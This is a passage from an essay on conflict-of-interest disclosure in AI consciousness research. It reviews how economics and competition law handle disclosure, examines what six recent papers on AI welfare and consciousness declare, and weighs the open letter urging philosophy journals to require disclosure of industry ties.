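Nobody knows how well economists comply, and there is no equivalent of Open Payments for economists that could settle the question. The AEA publishes every disclosure statement, so Barrios and colleagues could estimate how many papers are potentially conflicted, but they could not see what authors had left out. Theory papers had fewer potential conflicts than empirical ones, which suggests that a philosophy journal might find fewer still. Only 2% of the economists in their survey believed that academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately. That is opinion rather than measurement, but it is damning more than ten years after the rule began, and it means that honest authors are under suspicion because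 of what others have done.

The policy is also binding only on people who submit to the AEA's own journals. It merely "urges" economists to follow the same principles in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony, where much of the trouble began. Conlow (2024), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, criticizes economics for having no rules that forbid conflicts or require their disclosure, unlike medicine and law. This criticism overlooks the journal policy but is fair for much of economists' work outside journals.

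### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust in the United States) deals with monopolies, mergers and cartels. Much of its scholarship interprets cases and argues about what the law should be, so its methods are closer to those of philosophy than to those of medicine. The companies it regulates also have a great deal at stake. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid for academic papers on policy questions that affected it, and that some of the professors had not disclosed the money. In Chillin'Competition (2020), a competition-law blogger recalled worrying at the time, above all, that without clear rules critics could dismiss any opinion by suggesting that somebody must have paid for it.

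In 2018 the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) unanimously approved a declaration of ethics. Later that year Ibanez Colomo, an editor of the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*, announced in *JECLAP endorses ASCOLA's Declaration of ethics* (2018) that the journal would assume that any author claiming an academic affiliation abides by the declaration.

ASCOLA revised its disclosure policy in 2025. Giorgio Monti, who chaired the drafting committee, told ProMarket that the declaration's only rule is an obligation to disclose. Members may take outside money and still speak at the society's events. The new version is shorter and leaves more to the author's judgement, but it gives guidance on interviews and social media as well as papers and talks. It also encourages members to press conference organisers, journals and universities to adopt their own rules. Eben, who helped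 to draft it, said the basic expectations had not changed since 2018.

Under Jonathan Kanter, who ran it until December 2024, the US Justice Department's antitrust division went further and set a consequence for not disclosing. *Disclosure Practices for Competition Experts and Competition Research* states that if a company submits research without revealing whether it funded the work, the division will generally treat it as "interested advocacy". For speakers at the division's own events, the policy resembles the AEA's but also covers support that a speaker reasonably expects to receive in future. This would include an expected consulting contract, which most disclosure rules miss. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission's economists began asking speakers at their events to declare conflicts at the start of their talks, ProMarket (2025) reported.

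ASCOLA's drafters found that some competition-law journals had sophisticated disclosure policies while others had none, and that very few countries had rules. ProMarket's managing editor thinks people have become more forthcoming over the past few years, and the Chillin'Competition blogger also saw "enormous progress" by 2020. These are impressions from people who favour disclosure, and neither person gives figures for how many authors comply.

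Monti thinks an editor should reject a one-sided paper whether or not its author declares a sponsor, but should not reject a paper because of who paid for it. He would worry if journals filled up with funded papers that all argued the same way, though he doesn't think his own journal is close to that. He also has the impression that companies readily fund work on the faults of regulation and seldom fund work on how to regulate better. No single paper's disclosure would reveal such an effect on the research agenda.

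## What papers on AI consciousness declare now

Journals enforce most academic disclosure rules, but much of the best-known writing on AI consciousness first appears elsewhere. Researchers post preprints (papers put online before peer review), nonprofits and companies publish reports, and executives write essays on their own websites. These authors mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about their ties.

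Six documents from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of what authors choose to reveal. They include a report that a developer helped to fund, papers by staff at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and a sceptical paper from people outside the industry. They are an illustrative sample, picked for their influence or their differing positions, so they can't show how common any practice is. The same six questions apply to each of them:

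- Who paid for the work?
- Who employs the authors?
- Do the authors own shares in a developer?
- Have they done consulting for one?
- Did a developer give them special access to models or data?
- Do they explain how any of these ties might bear on their conclusions?

The ICMJE form that medical journals use covers roughly the first five items and leaves readers to work out the sixth. Omitting the sixth is a bigger problem in AI consciousness research, because readers often can't tell which conclusion would suit a developer.

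### *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that by around 2035 some AI systems will be conscious or have a morally important kind of agency. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating those systems decently. Seven of the ten authors list only a university as their employer. The other three list Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, and one of them also lists Anthropic.

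"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" thanks Anthropic in its acknowledgements "for financial support for initial research that led to this independent report". This honestly discloses that a developer with a stake in the subject helped to pay for the work, but it leaves out the amount, who received it and what the "initial research" consisted of. "Independent" presumably means that Anthropic had no say over the text, but the report doesn't state this. Medical editors would have asked for a description of the funder's part in the work, and the American Economic Association would have asked whether the funder had a right to review it. The people Barrios and colleagues surveyed cared more about review rights than about the size of a fee, so it would have helped the authors to state that Anthropic had no right of review, if that was true.

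The authors also thank more than thirty people for "helpful feedback and discussion" without giving anyone's employer. Two of them, Sam Bowman and Amanda Askell, worked at Anthropic. Readers can learn this about Bowman from the introduction, which quotes his argument, made in a personal capacity, that Anthropic should "lay the groundwork for AI welfare commitments", but they would have to know it already about Askell. Taking comments from a funder's staff is not improper, and they may understand the systems better than anyone outside, but it is one more reason to explain what "independent" means.

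The report deals more carefully with Kyle Fish, who lists both Eleos AI and Anthropic. A note on the title page states that he did the work at Eleos AI before joining Anthropic in the autumn of 2024. This is more informative than most affiliation lines because it roughly dates the move and separates the research from the new job.

Anthropic hired Fish to work on AI welfare, and the report recommends that leading AI companies immediately "hire or appoint" someone responsible for AI welfare. This isn't evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him, and his nine co-authors made the same recommendation. But a job under discussion is also a tie to a company. Under a rule like the US antitrust division's, which covers expected future support, Fish would have had to disclose whether he already expected the job while he was working on the report.

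The report has no competing-interests section, and there is nothing about shares, consulting or model access on its title page or in its acknowledgements. Leaving out model access matters little, because the argument is based on published theories rather than tests of unreleased models. Shareholdings are a more important omission, since technology companies commonly pay their staff partly in stock.

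The report comes closest to the sixth question in a passage on oversight. According to that passage, companies have a reason to make AI safe, because unsafe AI exposes them to damages and liability, but they "might not have an incentive to pursue welfare for such reasons". If so, a developer's interests conflict with the report's recommendations, which would make Anthropic's funding less worrying.

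One of the report's recommendations is that companies make sure their language models treat AI welfare as a serious and open question when they discuss it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does roughly this. The report may have influenced Anthropic, conversations with Anthropic's staff may have influenced the report, or the two may have agreed from the start. Readers could judge between these explanations more easily if the report described Anthropic's part in the research instead of only including a line of thanks.

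### Microsoft's paper on "seemingly conscious AI"

In *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming* (2025), Suleyman warned that many people would start to believe AI systems were conscious, and that this belief would do harm even if false. He and several colleagues at Microsoft wrote about the same concern in a 2026 paper, *Seemingly Conscious AI Risk*. They define the risks as arising from "the perception of consciousness alone", which lets them set aside whether any AI system is or could be conscious.

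*Seemingly Conscious AI Risk* states that "All authors are employed by Microsoft", as quoted in Stephen Martin's critical blog post, *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"* (2026). Martin objects that the paper never calls this a conflict of interest. He argues that developers would face heavy costs if the law or public opinion required them to protect the welfare of their systems, and that the paper counts some steps towards such protection as risks. One passage he quotes warns that worries about AI consciousness could lead to pauses and so to "large-scale reductions in R&D efforts". Microsoft is one of the companies that would have to make those reductions.

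The missing word "conflict" matters least, because anyone who reads the statement knows who employs the authors, and medical journals don't ask authors to label their own ties as conflicts either. Martin has a stronger case about the missing explanation. The paper presents a slowdown in AI research as a loss to society, and a reader could easily miss that it would also be a loss to the authors' employer, which one more sentence would have made clear.

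Martin also says, without giving evidence, that everyone who wrote the paper owns Microsoft stock. This may well be true, but the statement he quotes covers only employment, so he and other readers can only guess.

Martin's point about the paper's survey is more serious. He says the authors surveyed 14 experts who worked on the future of AI and on responsible AI at "a major technology company", which they did not name. He asks whether these experts also work at Microsoft but doesn't establish that they do. If they do, the authors presented their own colleagues' answers as expert opinion, and some of those colleagues may work under Suleyman. If they work somewhere else, all 14 still share an employer and probably some of its outlook.

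A disclosure form would not reveal this, because it covers the authors and not the people they survey. The information belongs in the description of the method, along with how the authors chose the experts. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep a survey's participants anonymous, but those reasons don't seem to extend to the name of a company with so many employees.

Martin's remaining objection is that the paper discusses the danger of treating AI as conscious when it isn't, but not the danger of treating a conscious system as a tool. Long and colleagues discuss both errors and conclude that either could cause grave harm. Disclosure can do little about a one-sided choice of topic, though it lets readers see who made the choice. Researchers outside the big developers also worry about mistaken belief in AI consciousness, so the topic itself isn't suspicious.

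### Naming an employer, naming a funder and declaring a conflict

In *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026), an issue of a newsletter about digital minds, Will, Mitch and colleagues summarise Martin's post in one sentence, reporting that he criticises the Microsoft paper for "failing to disclose the authors' financial conflict of interest". Someone who read only that sentence would think the authors had concealed where they worked, but Martin himself says they had stated it.

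Critics could avoid this confusion by distinguishing three kinds of statement. An author who names an employer tells readers who paid their salary when the paper came out. An author who names a funder tells readers who paid for that particular work, which may be someone else. For example, a philosopher employed by a university can write a paper with a grant from a developer. An author who declares a conflict tells readers that some tie could reasonably be thought to influence their judgement on the question. The Microsoft authors named their employer, and Long and colleagues named both employers and a funder, but none of the statements quoted so far declares a conflict.

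*When AI Says It Feels* (2026), a paper on AI systems that talk about having feelings, has an exemplary funding statement. It lists a grant from Kakenhi, the research programme of a public Japanese funding body, and gives the grant number. Readers can therefore look up the grant, which they couldn't do if the statement listed only "financial support for initial research".

Company researchers often name their employer and add a disclaimer. In *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions*, Iulia-Maria Comșa (2026) names Google DeepMind as her employer and notes that her views are not necessarily the company's. A disclaimer of this sort mostly protects the employer from being associated with the author's opinions. Readers worried about the company's influence on the paper would learn more from knowing whether anyone there had to approve it, and whether the company would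 have let her publish the opposite conclusion.

Comșa, who has a tie to Google, argues that nobody can currently be certain what AI systems experience, if anything, so researchers should concentrate on why people perceive them as conscious. That focus could suit a developer, because studies of users' perceptions can't show that a product is suffering. Comșa raises much the same objection herself. She grants that a system's experiences, if it has any, don't depend on what people think of it, and that the ethical consequences could be enormous if every conversation created and then ended a conscious being. Schwitzgebel, a university philosopher, is just as doubtful that anyone can settle the question soon, so Comșa's tie to Google isn't needed to explain her conclusion.

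In another Google DeepMind paper, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel ask how a society can live with deep disagreement over AI consciousness, according to Will and colleagues. Together with the Microsoft paper, that makes three papers by developers' staff about how people respond to AI that might be conscious, rather than about whether it is. An agenda effect could produce this pattern, but three papers are far too few to show one, and Anthropic's researchers have studied the model itself. In one version of Claude, they identified 171 internal "emotion vectors", patterns of activity that influence how the model behaves, but they did not claim that it feels anything.

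Organisations other than developers also have a stake in whether AI systems are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that giving AI systems legal rights would cause humans to lose power. They recommend that people keep legal control of AI systems, and that developers adopt "qualiaphobic" designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They list their affiliations as Bicameral Labs and the Future of Life Institute.

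Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Earlier in 2026 he publicly welcomed President Trump's support for an AI "kill switch". Readers who know the institute will take this into account, but others can't learn it from the affiliation line. The American Economic Association would treat the institute's political stake in the subject like a company's financial stake. If Microsoft's authors should include a sentence explaining how their employer's interests bear on the paper, Aguirre should do the same for the institute's interests.

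*The Rights Monster* has a section on the authors' use of AI but none on competing interests. *When AI Says It Feels* discloses in its acknowledgements that ChatGPT helped with the grammar, and that both ChatGPT and Claude helped with the code and an internal review of the paper. Ordinary use of a commercial chatbot is hardly a tie to its maker, but it is odd that readers can learn whether a chatbot helped write these papers and not whether the authors own shares in the company that built it.

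Yates (2026), in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, a post on the Journal of Medical Ethics blog, has a different complaint about declarations of AI use. He thinks they work as free advertising, because they name commercial products in a growing share of scientific papers. The spread of these declarations shows how fast researchers can adopt a new kind of declaration.

### The Butlin and Lappas principles

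If researchers were going to set rules about money for themselves, a natural place would be a code of conduct for the field. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, offer one. They address it to companies, universities and independent researchers, including organisations that train advanced AI without meaning to study consciousness at all, since those could create a conscious system by accident. In outline, the five principles are:

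1. **Objectives.** Organisations should give priority to research that helps to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems and to understand the benefits and risks of AI consciousness.
2. **Development.** They should try to build conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to those objectives, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering.
3. **Phased approach.** They should move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
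4. **Knowledge sharing.** They should make their findings available, except where the information would help irresponsible people to build conscious systems and mistreat them.
5. **Communication.** They should avoid overconfident or misleading statements, and acknowledge how uncertain the subject is.

None of the five principles concerns who pays for research or whether the researchers are independent. The third comes closest because it involves outside experts, but it doesn't cover who should choose them or whether the organisation may pay them. A developer could follow all five principles while funding all the research on its own models and choosing the researchers. Butlin and Lappas suggest that investors and other funders could require organisations to adopt the principles, but they don't discuss what else a funder might require.

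This isn't a serious fault in a paper about the risk of creating beings that suffer. The fourth and fifth principles would also help a little with conflicts of interest, because a developer that followed them would find it harder to hide an inconvenient finding or to announce with great confidence whichever answer suited it.

Butlin and Lappas name their employers on the first page. Patrick Butlin was at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and Theodoros Lappas was at the Athens University of Economics and Business and at Conscium, a London company that works on machine consciousness. Listing both of Lappas's positions is useful because a reader who saw only the university would not know about his other employer's commercial interest in the subject. Conscium might gain if AI developers had to consult outside experts, though that interest is small and speculative compared with Microsoft's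 or Anthropic's.

Affiliations also go out of date. The first page of the 2025 paper places Butlin at Oxford, which was accurate when he wrote it. By the middle of 2026 he was a senior research lead at Eleos AI, which had carried out an outside review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Readers tend to assume that a paper's declarations are still current.

### Shares in a listed developer

None of the statements quoted above mentions shares. While Anthropic was a private company, few people other than its employees and investors had shares to declare. Its shares went on public sale at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and closed that day 17% higher, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A philosopher with no other connection to Anthropic can now own shares in it, and so can the person who reviews the philosopher's paper.

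Shares are also easier to overlook than a salary. When a researcher moves from a developer to a university, the new affiliation replaces the old one on later papers, but the researcher may keep the shares for years. Their value depends on the company's profits, which would fall if duties to AI systems were expensive, so shareholders have a direct interest in what this research concludes.

A rule on shares would need to set how large a holding must be before it is declared. Under the $5,000 threshold in the US health research regulation, someone who bought 55 Anthropic shares for $4,565 at the offering price, and had no other income from the company, would have had nothing to report. By the end of the first day, the same shares were worth about $5,340, above the threshold. A rule for AI research could avoid this dependence on the share price by covering any direct holding, as the ICMJE form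 does.

It would also have to leave out investments that people don't choose. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, make up a large part of ordinary index funds, so almost any academic with a pension has an indirect stake in AI. The health regulation already exempts mutual funds and retirement accounts if the researcher doesn't control what they buy. Without a similar exemption, nearly everyone in AI consciousness research would declare a conflict, and readers would learn nothing from the declarations.

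### Work published outside journals

Journals can make disclosure a condition of publication. Preprint servers generally screen papers for subject and basic quality and leave declarations to the authors. Hoel and Aguirre published their working paper on a dedicated website, and Suleyman published his September attack on Anthropic's welfare work on his personal site. None of them had to satisfy an editor before publishing.

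When a company reports on its own model, its interest is obvious. Anthropic, for example, publishes its welfare assessments of Claude in "system cards", the documents that describe each new model. The terms on which outsiders contributed are harder to see. The card for Claude Mythos drew on reviews by Eleos AI and a clinical psychiatrist, but readers can't tell from Anthropic's name on the cover whether it paid them or could have changed what they wrote.

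Some of these papers will later appear in journals that require a declaration, but by then they may already have influenced lawmakers. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit legal personhood for AI, and legislators looking for arguments on either side will not wait for peer review. In the discussion under Martin's post, one participant argued for putting the motives behind Suleyman's reasoning on record now so that a policymaker who takes up the subject later can find them.

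Work that is published quickly can still include a declaration. medRxiv, the main preprint server for medicine, requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests before it will post a paper. Blogs can include declarations too. The Journal of Medical Ethics blog prints "Competing Interests: None to declare" below Yates's post, so readers can tell that he considered the question and reported no competing interests. Neither medRxiv nor a blog can do much to check what authors declare. A journal that discovers an omission can publish a correction or retract the paper, but nobody can make the owner of a personal website add a missing declaration.

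## The proposal that philosophy journals require disclosure

In July 2026 two American philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking every philosophy journal to require authors to disclose ties that could create a conflict of interest. Both study how industries have used research to mislead the public, most famously about tobacco, and they worry that AI companies could use philosophy the same way. The letter doesn't single out AI consciousness, but people with the ties it describes have written some of the best-known work on that subject.

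### What the letter asks for

O'Connor and Callender want authors to disclose, when they submit a paper, any potential conflict of interest that "would reasonably appear to relate to their research". The main passage, which appears in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), gives examples of two kinds:

- Financial conflicts include a job or consultancy, a grant, and shares in a relevant company.
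- Non-financial conflicts include past and present affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, free access to data or models, and close friendships or family ties with a relevant company's employees.

The non-financial examples matter more for AI consciousness research because they include free model access, which a funding statement can leave out. The examples also have no minimum sum or time limit, whereas the American Economic Association (AEA) sets both.

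The philosopher Victor Kumar discusses other parts of the letter in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, including a call for "retroactive disclosures", which authors would add to papers they have already published. The letter also mentions correction and retraction as possible responses when an author fails to disclose, and it extends the principle to all outside funding, not only money from AI companies. Its closing paragraph invites departments and professional organisations to consider their own policies and adds that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure".

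Daniel Greco, the philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, took the proposal to mean that disclosures would appear at the end of articles. He is presumably right, because one of the letter's stated aims is public trust, and a declaration kept in an editor's files would do nothing for that.

The letter had about 170 signatories on July 6, 2026, when O'Connor and Callender explained it on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The requirement would affect some of the signatories. Patrick Lin, who described himself as "squarely in the population this letter has in view", signed the letter and then raised most of the practical objections to it. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor told the journal Science, which also covered the letter, that there had been "much, much more connection between industry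 and philosophy" over the past five years.

### What philosophy journals already require

Some philosophy journals had disclosure rules before the letter. *Philosophy of Science*, a leading journal in O'Connor and Callender's field, has an especially detailed one, published in Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*. Authors must disclose all "restricted" research funding from the past 36 months, whether or not it paid for the paper. Funding is restricted if its source limits how the recipient may use it, as with most project grants. The rule has no test of relevance, so authors don't have to decide which of their funders could raise suspicion. They must declare a public research council's grant for work on quantum mechanics in the same way as a developer's grant for work on chatbots.

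The journal also asks authors, in softer language, to disclose unrestricted funds and any other association that people could reasonably think relevant, including personal and contractual ones. Authors should declare anything they are unsure about. The journal publishes all these disclosures with the article unless the author and editors agree that an item is irrelevant.

If an AI developer gives a philosopher $50,000 for a named project, *Philosophy of Science* requires her to declare it, but the journal only asks her to declare the same sum if she can spend it on any research she likes. This is an odd place to draw the line for AI research, since she might well feel more grateful for the unrestricted gift. Free access to a model isn't funding in the ordinary sense, so the journal probably only asks for its disclosure too.

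Other journals have less detailed policies. *Philosophy* requires a competing-interest declaration from every author, according to Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* requires authors to disclose potential conflicts, "financial or otherwise", according to its *Publication Ethics and Policies*. *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* is more likely to publish a paper on machine consciousness. In its *Publication Ethics*, the editors ask authors, reviewers and other editors to report actual and potential conflicts to the editorial board, including any that arise after submission, but a report to the board does not by itself inform readers.

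O'Connor and Callender's remark that philosophy's disclosure norms are "basically non-existent" is therefore too strong if it describes journals' written rules. It may fairly describe what philosophers do, but no well-known study has counted their declarations. The letter's wording is more careful, since it asks journals to "strengthen or implement" policies.

The Journal of Philosophy is one of the discipline's most selective journals. It accepted four of the 238 papers it received in spring 2024. Its submission instructions from around that time covered word counts, file names and abusive language towards staff, but not conflicts of interest. Soon after the letter came out, a Daily Nous commenter named Alyssa wrote that the journal's editors had received it and would consider it before reopening to submissions the next month. She was probably Alyssa Timin, whom the journal's *Editorial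 Team* lists as managing editor. According to a notice from the journal, the editors had stopped taking submissions in January to clear a backlog and expected to reopen on August 17.

Since then, there has been no widely reported announcement of a new rule on industry ties from that journal or any other in philosophy. Editors have had a more urgent AI problem. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) describes journals trying to write policies on authors' use of AI while AI-generated submissions flood some of them. Editors who are busy checking whether a person wrote a paper may not get round to asking who paid the author.

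Five months is also a short time for a reform of this kind. According to an article published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), journals have been the main force behind public disclosure in science. The article also cites a 2001 study in which only 16% of general science and medical journals had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Medical journals were well behind their present standard a generation ago.

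### The case for disclosure

The argument for the letter has four premises:

1. Companies have a stake in what some philosophers conclude.
2. A tie to a company can influence a paper through choices that readers can't see.
3. Disclosure helps readers notice that influence and allow for it.
4. Disclosure costs authors and journals little.

If all four are true, a journal seems to have little reason to refuse. Few of the letter's critics reject the conclusion outright. Kumar, Greco and Lin accept some form of disclosure, and they disagree with O'Connor and Callender mostly about how much it matters, how far it should extend and what might come next.

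### Industry's stake and the balance of the literature

For most of its history, philosophy had little that industry wanted to buy. O'Connor and Callender joke that no stove manufacturer was paying Descartes when he had his visions in a room with a stove. Technology companies now want philosophers for their expertise in ethics and AI safety, according to *News*, a column in Philosophy Now (Steinbauer 2026). Money is also reaching neighbouring fields. *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor 2026) raises concerns about the $200 million that Anthropic is offering to the social sciences.

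An AI developer would care if courts or customers came to believe that its models were conscious. The premise therefore holds for research on AI consciousness, even if it fails in areas of philosophy where companies hire philosophers without caring what any particular paper concludes.

Kumar accepts that philosophers with industry ties have a conflict of interest. But drawing partly on Peter Königs, he thinks academics' own incentives to criticize AI matter more. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature slightly less one-sided. A journal editor added some evidence in a comment under Kumar's essay, reporting that nearly a dozen submissions had read like AI writing and that their most common argument was that relying on AI is bad for human knowledge.

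Callender replied that a funded minority can still do great damage, and pointed to Fred Singer and a handful of others who had a huge effect on climate change denial. He also mentioned the use of industry-funded reports in Congress, local commissions and the press. Kumar answered that he had been responding to the worry that industry was flooding the field, and still called the request for disclosure "correct but misleading".

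Even if Kumar is right about the literature as a whole, the case for disclosure is no weaker. Suppose 90 of 100 papers attack AI because their authors want jobs, and ten defend it because a company paid for them. Readers of those ten papers still need to know about the money, and the other 90 don't make the ten more reliable. The two biases may not cancel out, since they may concern different questions.

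It doesn't follow that the 90 critics should declare their career incentives. *Why I declare a conflict of interest and you should not* (2025) discusses the broader question of whether authors should disclose the pressure to publish as a conflict. Nearly every academic author is under that pressure, so readers would learn little from its disclosure. A grant from a developer is worth declaring partly because most authors don't have one.

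Kumar is more persuasive about charitable foundations. The Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. Kumar cites a report in The Atlantic in which academics described twisting their research to fit. Even if Mellon, like most funders, pays for a topic and not for a conclusion, some topics favour some conclusions. A philosopher who thinks that unregulated markets are the best cure for poverty, for example, would probably struggle to win a social-justice grant.

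Foundations also support work close to AI consciousness. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, October 2026) reported that the foundation Good Ventures had given $5.3 million for a research group at the London School of Economics. The group will mainly study the effects of advanced AI, but it will also consider how to weigh the interests of different beings, "be they human, animal, or perhaps even artificial". Good Ventures has affected which questions philosophers will spend the next few years on, as any donor of that size would, though there is no sign that it wants a particular answer.

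O'Connor thinks industry is different because companies often get involved in academia to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that organised religions and political parties sometimes protect dangerous things too. A journal need not settle this if its rule covers every outside funder, as *Philosophy of Science*'s rule on restricted funding does. Kumar follows the same principle. His essay ends by declaring a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation, and he states that he has taken no money from the AI industry.

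### Checking an argument by reading it

A philosopher might say that she doesn't need to know who paid for an argument because she can judge the reasoning for herself, whereas readers of a drug trial have to trust that the researchers counted the patients properly. Rejecting an argument because of its author's circumstances is also a textbook fallacy. Kumar mocks it by imagining a reader who finds an argument about AI sound but can't accept the conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic.

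Kumar accepts the contrast but thinks it misleads, because readers can't see every choice the author made. How much this matters depends on the kind of argument. Take a simple one:

- Any system that broadcasts information widely among specialised processes is probably conscious.
- This language model broadcasts information in that way.
- So this language model is probably conscious.

Any competent reader can check that the conclusion follows from the premises. The general claim about broadcasting is harder to check, because the author may have thought of a good counterexample and left it out. The claim about the model may rest on measurements that only the author and the developer have seen. In that case readers have to trust the author, much as doctors have to trust the people who ran a trial.

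The objection is strongest for purely conceptual papers, such as one arguing that nothing without a body could be conscious. If a reader notices that the paper ignores an important counterargument, she can say so in print whether or not a company paid for the omission. Disclosure helps her only if it prompts her to look for an omission she would otherwise have missed.

In their letter, O'Connor and Callender also say that philosophical writing on AI now reaches people far outside the discipline. A legislator's assistant reading about AI consciousness probably can't think of a counterexample that a paper leaves out, and would have more use for a note about funding. But the assistant may well read the argument in a newspaper column, which a journal's rule doesn't cover.

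A declared tie is still not a reason to reject a paper. A commenter called CynthiaP wanted the letter to be clearer that nobody should assume a scholar is biased because a company once paid for a trip to a meeting. She thought attending such meetings could even improve someone's work on, for example, institutional corruption. Spending time inside an AI company might likewise improve a philosopher's work by showing them how its engineers train the models.

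### What readers gain

Kumar writes in his essay that disclosure alerts readers to bias and shows where independent research is needed, but in the comments under O'Connor and Callender's post he doubts that it will be effective. The evidence from other fields is also mixed. Disclosure barely affected medical reviewers' scores, but in a survey by Barrios and colleagues it lowered trust.

Disclosure may also fail when readers approve of the funder. Kumar compares telling academics about a progressive foundation's grant to "telling the choir that you're funded by the church". Disclosing a grant from a developer such as Anthropic might similarly reassure readers who admire the company for studying model welfare. It might also make sceptics of AI consciousness suspicious of the paper, which would push the two groups further apart.

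No disclosure form can capture unpaid enthusiasm. The philosopher Marc Champagne commented that, when it comes to AI, "many will rush to do the apologetics for free."

Confidentiality is a more serious gap. CynthiaP asked what should happen when a researcher has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a company, and nobody in the discussion answered her. The question is pressing for anyone who studies an unreleased model. A sensible rule would let authors keep the contents of an agreement secret but require them to disclose that it exists and name the company. If an author can't disclose even that, an editor would have good grounds to reject the paper, because publishing it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

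Retroactive statements would give readers a fuller record of papers that predate the rule but will shape the debate for years. Kumar objects that they impose a norm that did not exist when the authors submitted their work. That is a good reason not to punish old omissions, but a weaker reason not to ask for statements. A journal could invite past authors to add one and reserve corrections for papers submitted after the rule began. Retraction seems too harsh for most failures to disclose, as Kumar suggests, because an undisclosed conflict does not make a sound argument unsound. It would make more sense when readers can no longer trust a paper's evidence.

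J.P. Loo suggested the neater solution of having each philosopher keep a public register of interests. Loo's example was a philosopher whose subsidised trips to snail farms seem too trivial to mention until the philosopher starts writing about taxation with money from the snail industry. The register would show how someone's ties had changed over time without the need to update old papers. It would suit AI consciousness research, where people move between universities, nonprofits and developers within a few years. Loo knew of no discipline that does this, and a register that authors maintain themselves would still depend on their honesty.

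### The burden on authors

Lin worried mainly about paperwork. The US National Science Foundation already asks researchers to list their collaborations and affiliations, each as a separate entry on its form. He doubted that he could find out who had sponsored all his conference trips over the past 20 years, and asked whether it should matter if a sponsor were someone as controversial as Elon Musk. He also wondered whether it mattered that nearly everything he had written about Musk was critical.

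Even the existing rules on travel confused the people discussing them. O'Connor said that professors in California already have to disclose privately funded trips. Lin, who also teaches there, replied that this applies only to staff who make decisions for the university or to trips that are part of a research grant. He added that the policies of Science and Nature, which the letter cites as models, don't mention travel. But Science does ask for relevant political and religious beliefs, which are not among the letter's examples.

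The history of medicine gives a reason to require disclosure of at least some travel. According to Ciurria (2025), a philosopher who studies donors' influence on universities, drug companies classified the holidays they gave to doctors as "continuing medical education". In the 1990s the American and Canadian medical associations restricted gifts worth more than $100, after evidence that large gifts influenced what doctors prescribed.

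Callender would not set a fixed threshold, but he would start to worry if AI ethics conferences were all lavish events in Hawaii, with little serious discussion and no invitations for people who favour regulating AI. That is sensible, but it would be hard to turn into a question on a disclosure form. Under CynthiaP's more practical test, authors should declare an all-expenses-paid trip if its subject overlaps with their paper's. With a 36-month limit, and an exemption for conferences where a developer is only one of many sponsors, most philosophers would have very few trips to list.

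Rules about disclosing friendships are harder to write. Kumar thinks that the item on close relationships with employees is too broad, and in a small field it would apply to many people. A published statement would also reveal something about the friend, who isn't the one submitting the paper. CynthiaP suggested giving such details only to readers who ask for them. Journals could also copy the AEA, which requires authors to declare the relevant ties of close relatives and partners, but not those of friends. An author could still tell the editor about a close friendship in confidence, so that the editor does not choose the friend as a referee.

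Lin proposed that journals start with what the law or the discipline's customs already require, and add to it later if they want to. This would reduce resistance but leave out too much. For example, philosophers have no custom of declaring free access to AI models. The letter's list is better on this point, and authors could declare such access in one sentence.

### Fear of exclusion

Greco did not object to disclosure and said he would be happy for readers to know about his own work for an AI company. He was more concerned about O'Connor and Callender's remark that disclosure was a first step and "likely not the last we'll need". He wrote that a norm against reviewing papers by people with industry ties "would be something else entirely".

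Callender replied that they were asking for "transparency, not disassociation", although he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also described measures in between. For example, the University of California lets its researchers take tobacco money, but doing so triggers a special review.

Kumar was not satisfied. He argues that if AI companies resemble tobacco companies, disclosure is a strangely mild response, because nobody would be content for a cigarette company's hired scientists just to add a note to their papers. He suspects that many signatories believe AI is that harmful and will eventually want journals to ban industry-funded authors, or will shun them informally. He recalls the open letter that demanded the retraction of Rebecca Tuvel's article on transracialism in the journal Hypatia. Kumar got no direct answer when he asked Callender, under the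 Daily Nous post, whether AI companies are less harmful than tobacco and oil companies and, if not, why philosophers shouldn't cut ties with them.

Kumar's fear has some basis, because some universities and journals began refusing tobacco money and tobacco-funded papers in the early 2000s. But the drug industry is a better guide to what usually happens. Medical journals have required authors to declare drug-company funding for decades, and they still publish thousands of industry-funded trials. The case for disclosure also requires only that companies have a stake in the conclusions, which is true of many useful and mostly harmless industries.

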